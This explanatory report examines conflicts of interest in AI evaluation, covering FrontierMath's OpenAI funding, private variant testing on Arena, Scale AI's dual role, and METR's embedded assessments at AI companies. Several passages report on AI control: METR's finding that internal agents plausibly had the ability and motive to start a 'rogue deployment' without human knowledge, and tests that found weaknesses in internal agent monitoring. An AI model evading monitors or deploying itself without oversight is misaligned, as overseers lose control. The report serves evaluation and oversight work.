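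The donor, the government institute and the companies all gave cyberattacks a high priority. They may have reached that view separately because the danger is real, or they may share advisers and assumptions. Some funders also work together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the UK's public research agency ARIA. If one partner withdrew, the others could continue to fund the subject.

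### What companies leave to outsiders

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and concluded that commercial and competitive pressures often favour record scores over wider social concerns. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage of those concerns more directly, using 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders.

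The study covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it didn't mention, 1 if it mentioned the subject vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave a concrete result with enough detail for readers to understand it. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

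Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They found outside work by searching for the seven subjects, so a paper on bias would nearly always contain a detailed test of bias. They included a developer's report because it accompanied a model, whether or not it covered any of the subjects. The scores also measure how fully a result was reported, not whether the test was good.

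The gaps within developers' reports are more informative. Only 8% of these reports covered data and moderation labour, and outsiders could rarely fill that gap because the developers hold the records. Average scores for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. One interviewee at a company said that firms didn't want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything." Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator.

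Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias declined, though less steadily. The average score for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023. The paper discloses that some members of the research team had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

These results suggest an agenda effect inside the companies. They provide little evidence about whether donors neglect everyday harms, because the study left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, whose subjects, such as biosecurity, were outside its scope. The study does show that outsiders produce detailed work on bias, even though Open Philanthropy's 2023 call excluded that topic.

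### The dispute over catastrophic and everyday risks

Kalkar and colleagues worry that new laws will make the focus on catastrophic risks permanent. The laws concern independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. They think employers, hospitals and public agencies that use AI need evidence about how it works in their own settings. For example, an employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening would need an outside check. A test of the model alone wouldn't show whether the screening was fair.

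Kalkar and colleagues' survey of eight enacted or proposed US measures supports the argument only in part. Three of the measures, an Illinois law and two federal proposals, focus explicitly on catastrophic risks. California's verification law covers safety and risk in general, while Connecticut's pilot programme uses harm standards set by the state. But the Illinois law is the only enacted measure of the eight that requires developers to undergo audits. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill from Anthropic that would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A hiring system that unfairly rejected thousands of people would probably fall well below that threshold.

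Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, a company that could gain business if verification covered ordinary uses of AI. Like a company's stake in a narrow audit, that is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

Donors who concentrate on catastrophe can reply that few others were paying for such tests when they started. When outside researchers already study bias in detail, another million dollars may add more in areas with almost no tests. The possible scale of harm also matters. A donor who believes that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people would put the expected toll at 10,000 deaths a year, while a critic who thinks the chance is 1 in a million would put it at 10. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute depends on such probabilities, which better capability tests are meant to help estimate.

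The claim that tests of extreme risks are neglected was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because the UK institute, the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic have all paid for such tests. Donors can still argue that the work is unfinished, because models keep becoming too capable for the existing tests.

Some everyday harms may also get less attention because they are harder to study. A researcher can test hacking on a simulated network, but needs an employer's records to learn how a hiring tool treats disabled applicants. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that organisations often don't collect such information, a problem that more grants alone wouldn't solve. But difficulty is a poor explanation for the fall in environmental reporting, because companies had previously published the figures.

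### How to detect an agenda effect

An increase in the number of benchmarks after a funder's call is weak evidence that the call caused the increase. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the relevant AI safety benchmarks dated from 2023, before Open Philanthropy's call could have produced many results. Interest in the subject was already growing quickly.

A better test would compare research groups that won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. Let F be the number of hacking benchmarks that the funded groups produce in two years, and R the number from an equal number of rejected groups. The estimated effect of the grants is

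(F after − F before) − (R after − R before).

If the funded groups go from 5 benchmarks to 17 while the rejected groups go from 5 to 11, the estimated effect of the grants is 12 − 6 = 6 benchmarks, half of the funded groups' increase. This assumes that both sets of groups would have added the same number of benchmarks without the grants, so the rejected groups should be applicants that narrowly missed funding, not weak ones.

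Repeating the calculation for fairness benchmarks would test whether catastrophic-risk funding displaces other work. If the funded groups produced fewer fairness tests while the rejected groups produced as many as before, the grants probably drew effort away from fairness. If both produced as many as before, the grants added tests of hacking without displacing fairness work.

A funder's departure would also show whether the work depended on its money. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying for hacking benchmarks, researchers might keep building them with other funding. If they stopped, the benchmarks could still have been a good priority. For everyday harms, the main obstacle may instead be lack of access to company data. If a law forced companies to release data on energy use or labour, an increase in outside studies without new grants would suggest that it was.

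Researchers can watch for new laws and departing funders themselves, but they need a list of rejected proposals to compare funded projects with those that narrowly missed funding. Coefficient Giving has that list for its own calls for proposals and could share it confidentially with an outside research team.

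## What happens when AI companies pay for benchmarks?

Unlike most donors, AI companies have their own models to test on the benchmarks they pay for, so their money can affect the scores as well as the choice of subject. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built for OpenAI.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days. A model answers with a short program that returns a number or formula, so a computer can check the result and guessing almost never works. The problems have to stay secret because a model trained on the answers could repeat them.

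Epoch AI approached several funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed OpenAI's permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

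Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's funding before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but did not get it until OpenAI was about to announce its o3 model. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper therefore named no sponsor. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, a fifth version of the paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. Epoch AI did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers.

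In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Most of them had reportedly expected only Epoch AI to use their work. Had they known, anyone who didn't want to help a company improve its models would have had a reason to refuse. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). That explains why the public wasn't told, but only part of why the mathematicians weren't, because Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the project.

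Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise. Without breaking it, a company could still test each new version of a model on the problems and keep whatever changes raised the score. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath data to guide o3's development in any way.

The usual safeguard is a held-out set of problems whose answers the developer does not have. Besiroglu wrote as if Epoch AI already had one, but its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing it. Epoch AI then confirmed that it was finalising a set of 50 problems and would give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced its 25% score, nobody could check it using problems OpenAI had no answers to. Glazer believed the score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it.

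Gary Marcus, an AI sceptic, told *Fortune* that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, criticised the secret payment and OpenAI's privileged access. Jason Rute (2025), an AI researcher who acknowledged his own conflicts of interest, thought people were assuming the worst. People had loosely trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train directly on other benchmarks, and he saw no reason for them to stop with this one.

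### Why o3 later scored 10%

After o3's public release in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test and found a score of about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had said in December that its 25% score required "aggressive" computing settings, and its published results had also included a lower score.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better software to help the model plan and run code, or let the model compute for longer on each problem. It may also have used different problems, since an early version of the benchmark had 180 and Epoch AI's test used 290.

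There is evidence that the model had also changed. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs a set of visual reasoning puzzles that OpenAI did not commission. A preview of o3 had scored 76% on these puzzles in December, and 88% with more computing power. The released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released version was a different model with less computing power available. A similar drop on FrontierMath could therefore have happened without any misuse of the answers. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of one ARC dataset.

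A more direct test is to compare a model's results on the problems OpenAI has answers to with its results on the held-out problems. If access helped, the model should do better on the first group. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports such figures for GPT-5 Pro, a later OpenAI model, on 48 of the hardest problems. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of these, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once:

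- 3 of the 28 that OpenAI had answers to (11%)
- 5 of the 20 that it did not (25%)

The difference is the opposite of what critics feared, but it could easily be due to chance. If access made no difference and all 48 problems were equally hard, five or more of the eight solved problems would fall in the held-out set about 18% of the time. Eight is too few to rule out a modest advantage, and the result is only weak evidence about o3.

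Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath inflated a score. The secrecy still did harm, because for about six weeks readers believed that no AI company had paid for the benchmark, and for longer they did not know that one of the companies being tested had the answers.

### FrontierMath since the dispute

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to announce both publicly. It now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published an unflattering score of 2% on the hardest problems. Technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems and mostly counted as wrong answers, so that score may be too low.

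OpenAI is still a client of Epoch AI, whose *Our Funding* lists two projects with the company in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The newer benchmark consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, and the verifier is a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. This removes much of the old difficulty, since there is no answer key for a sponsor to see. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work, and Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to any buyer, according to its *FrontierMath*.

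Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems in the older benchmark, FrontierMath, contained errors, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). In June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which leaves 338. Every model's score rose, though the rankings stayed similar. The evidence that Epoch AI's mistakes had lowered scores across the field is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI had any advantage.

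Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark at its launch, scoring 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks by September. Benjamin Todd puts the best FrontierMath score that month at 94% in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). With so few problems left unsolved, the benchmark can no longer separate the best models well, regardless of who has access to the answers.

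### Private testing on Arena

A company can also gain an advantage on a benchmark it did not commission. Arena, formerly LMArena, began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 10 points above should win about 51%. Small leads still matter commercially. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

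*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million votes on 243 models. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on Arena under false names and published only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Google tested 10 variants in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

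Frequent testing also gives companies more data, because they can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together had received 30%. When they trained models on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data in the mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

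Arena disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the experiment does not measure the gain on Arena. Arena also denied that its testing policy was secret or favoured large companies. It had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's systems could handle.

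Several of the researchers had a stake in the rankings because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. By Arena's count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models there since January 2025. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear. Readers who saw a high score could not tell whether the developer had tested one variant or picked the best of 27.

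### How much luck adds to the best of 27

A company that tests many variants and publishes only the highest rating will usually publish one that is too high, even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so it is a little too high or too low by chance.

Suppose N variants have the same true rating μ, and each measured rating has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The highest measured rating is then, on average,

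μ + cσ, where c = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ is the probability that the other N − 1 errors are all below x. For N = 27, c is 2.00, so the top-scoring of 27 equally good variants looks, on average, two standard errors better than it is.

We need the standard error to turn this into points. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of about ±21 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points. Arena calculated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, which implies a standard error of about 5.

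| Variants tested | Average excess, in standard errors | If the standard error is 5 | If the standard error is 11 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points | 25 points |

On these assumptions, luck alone would have added 10 to 22 points to the score of the best of Meta's 27 variants. Singh and colleagues reported a much larger gain of roughly 100 points from a simulation of 10 variants. Their paper also gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with a larger gain for fewer variants. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the variants differed, and that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily.

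The two sides also interpreted the experiment with identical copies differently. Arena stressed that the margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company exploits such noise when it picks the highest score. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so the gap was large enough to change a model's rank.

New votes reduce the advantage. If a rating is roughly an average over all votes, a model with an 11-point excess from 3,000 private votes would keep about 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes (11 × 3,000/5,000) and about 2.5 points after 10,000. Arena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. More than half of the excess could remain when that label is removed. Discarding the private votes at release would remove the excess.

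Some of the gain may also be real. Arena argued that helping companies find their best model is useful, and a simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurements have a standard error of 10. Measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 14 points (the square root of 10² + 10²), and the top-rated of 27 variants would measure about 28 points above the average variant. On average, half of that lead is a real difference and half is luck. But the real half reflects what Arena's voters like, and the model need not be better at other work.

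Nobody outside Meta and Arena can calculate the actual effect for Llama 4, because the other variants' scores are not public. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score and allowing at most three variants at a time, but Arena did not commit to either in its reply.

Arena has since also acquired a financial conflict of interest. It became a company and in May 2025 raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in OpenAI and xAI, whose models Arena ranks. The private tests that Singh and colleagues counted took place before the round was announced, so the investment is unlikely to explain them. There is no published evidence that investors have influenced the ratings.

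### Scale AI as supplier and judge

Scale AI sells training data to AI companies and also ranks their models on its own leaderboards. It hires experts to write the questions and judge the answers, and it keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that OpenAI and Cohere appeared on Scale's website as customers while Scale was evaluating their models.

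The relationship was therefore public, but outsiders could not see whether the training data and the tests overlapped. Similar questions could appear in both. The same experts might also work on both, and prefer answers in the style they had taught a client's model to write. Either overlap could benefit a customer without anyone at Scale intending it.

Bansal and Maini simulated the second possibility with AI models in place of human experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 prompts, and they trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' answers to 805 new prompts. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it 39.1% of the time. Both judges saw the same answers, so the gap of nearly 12 percentage points must come from the judges rather than the models' quality.

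The experiment does not show which judge was closer to the truth, or whether human experts would differ by as much. Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in Scale's actual rankings. Maini also worked at DatologyAI, another company that prepares training data, so the paper has its own conflict of interest. Bansal and Maini propose separating the people who supply training data from those who evaluate models, and having evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties.

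In early 2025, Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge in many subjects. That June, Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive left to work for Meta. This creates a risk that Scale's tests will favour Meta's models. The risk is probably smaller for Humanity's Last Exam, because most of its questions are public and every developer can study them. Scale also runs leaderboards with private questions, and outsiders have to trust that Meta doesn't see those questions early. They could look for signs of favouritism by checking whether Meta's models rose on Scale's leaderboards after the sale but not on comparable tests run by others.

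## How independent are risk assessments when the company controls access?

Anyone who doubts a model's score on a public benchmark can at least try the released model. Risk assessments often cover a company's unreleased models and how its staff use them, so outsiders can't repeat the work without the company's consent. METR takes no fee for its assessments, but it still needs that consent.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on individual models or groups of models, published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR marks 12 as partnerships with the developers. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Every listed report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model therefore involved the company that built it. METR says it also occasionally tests models after release without the developer's involvement,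 but that is too late to influence the release.

To judge whether a company could lose control of its AI agents, METR needs access to the company's models and also has to know how staff use the agents, what has already gone wrong and how closely anyone watches them. The company can withhold this information, or share it on condition that METR keeps some of it secret. Such a condition gives the company a say in what METR publishes. Companies also keep building new models, so an evaluator soon needs permission again, and it has no right to further access except where new audit laws apply.

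### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and in May it published the results as its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the reasoning the models write before answering, and see unpublished information such as how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

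METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. According to METR's announcement, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. Readers can't compare the public report with the private ones, so they can't judge how much the companies' choices weakened the published case. However, the companies did allow a conclusion that was not very reassuring about their own operations.

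The results of a voluntary exercise also depend on which companies stay in it. Suppose ten companies join, four have a serious safety problem, and the evaluator finds all four problems. If three of those four companies leave silently before publication, readers see seven accurate reports, only one of which describes a serious problem, so the rate appears to be 14% when it is actually 40%. An evaluator could prevent this by naming the participants at the start or by reserving the right to say who left.

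### The pledges of September 2026

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with access close to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that they couldn't query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Limits like these can weaken an assessment even if the company never edits the report.

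In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

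Amodei compared the plan to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job and too close to Anthropic, and quoted METR's disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also shared a research centre with some of those employees.

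Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's power. Publicity gives METR some protection, because Anthropic would look bad if it expelled METR after an unflattering report. But this protection only works if METR can tell the public what happened.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, in The Next Web, the outlet that published Stan (2026), reports that Anthropic is paying for the work and conceded when announcing it that such an arrangement shouldn't work this way. The fee is a conflict of interest, but Accenture is so large that losing it would probably do little harm. METR would lose much of its work if the leading companies shut it out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend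 on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard more easily than the operational part.

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, which had already written a standard for third-party evaluations called AEF-1, published an open letter on embedded assessments. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to give evaluators the same access as their own senior risk assessors, and full control over what they write. It also asks for:

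- direct contact with the company's board
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits
- funding that would survive an unflattering report
- several evaluators at each company, free to say where they disagree

The letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, which could exclude many consulting firms. Several signatories run organisations that might do this work, so they have an interest in the rules. Under the letter's proposals, companies could still remove material, within a time limit, to protect important intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

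### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October, but one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

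The companies' replies confirmed part of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

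Anthropic's approval rule applies when an evaluator is new and has the most to lose, because it is still hoping for a second assignment. Some evaluators may have better terms. According to one contract seen by Reuters and noted by Stan, companies already using the contract let evaluators publish confidential details without consent.

METR set out its own approach to transparency on 14 October. Under the terms METR applied to Anthropic the next month, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. Anthropic's right to remove information was broader than the one in the Forum's letter, which covers only certain kinds of information.

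The evaluator's right to reveal cuts is valuable. Suppose the three companies in the earlier example stay in the exercise but delete the serious problem from their reports. Readers now see nine reports that describe no serious problem, and three of them are misleading. A notice that a company made cuts would help little if most of the other six had also removed trade secrets. Readers know much better where to be careful if the evaluator can say which conclusions depend on missing evidence.

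On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team's six members could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could require the team to remove some sensitive findings. Both reports can be true if Anthropic can't block METR's overall judgment but can make the team remove some of the details behind it.

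OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of assessments by four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of groups but judged that the agreements provided less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from the public. Anthropic says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Even a careful evaluator may come across information unrelated to the assessment.

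*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that companies could take precautions such as supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take off site, and vetting them beforehand. Contracts could also require evaluators to wait before taking certain other jobs.

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) also says that it sorts confidential information into six levels and that only the researchers directly involved may learn about unreleased models, which they discuss under codenames.

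These incidents are a reason for companies to be careful about sending secrets to a small nonprofit, but a weaker reason to refuse embedded assessments, because evaluators who work on a company's own premises and equipment don't need to store as much information elsewhere.

Some precautions would also make evaluators less independent. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams and stopping evaluators from working at two companies at once. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. An evaluator limited to one company would depend more on it and find it harder to compare companies as the Frontier Risk Report did.

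The hardest cases are when the same information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, if a company has found a way to make its models improve much faster, the public has reason to know how fast they might improve next year, but competitors would like to know the method. People who fear rapid AI progress might also want the method kept secret, since publishing it could speed up everyone else.

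Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call and now works at METR, argues in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict depends on difficult judgments that other scientists should be able to check. She adds that companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators if evaluators had to explain their evidence and methods.

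Cotra accepts that companies will remove some intellectual property and that evaluators have limited time. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra also wants companies to learn enough from each other's safety work to copy it. Commercial secrecy is less of an obstacle to this when the details concern safeguards than when they explain how to build better models.

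### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR began working at Anthropic before the September pledges. Between 12 August and 29 October, it used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

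METR published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its most general conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the removed material hard to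 describe without revealing it.

Readers can still examine part of the case. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said this lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

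The published figures support some acceleration but leave its size uncertain. METR's judgment of about 2 also drew on evidence that readers can't see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same access might therefore have reached a different figure.

It is also unclear which result would have suited Anthropic. A finding that its models were improving twice as fast would alarm people who fear losing control of AI, but it might attract investors in the month of the company's stock market listing. Keeping the details secret could slow a dangerous race and would protect Anthropic's lead. The stated reason for the cuts is consistent with both motives, and there is no published evidence that the listing influenced METR's estimate or Anthropic's decisions about what to remove.

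### Findings that went against Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said about AI-driven research in its August risk report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

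METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was equally consistent with 1.3, which would have been much less worrying. Only someone with access to the private report could have shown readers how close the estimate was to two.

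METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had been harsher in May, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. It found three main faults:

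- Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse.
- It counted one missing answer as a "no".
- It overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR said that, based on the report alone, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and no one had publicly reported the model doing so. METR published one review of the report as it first received it and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to rely on the first. This made it harder for Anthropic to correct the errors without readers knowing that the original had contained them.

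However, Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. METR says in its updated version that the May review did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR evidently kept its access despite these criticisms. Anthropic let it start the longer assessment three months after the May review, and announced employee-like access in October. OpenAI also continued to work with METR after the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 22 October, METR reported in its list of updates that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new weaknesses. This is good evidence that companies will tolerate some unwelcome findings.

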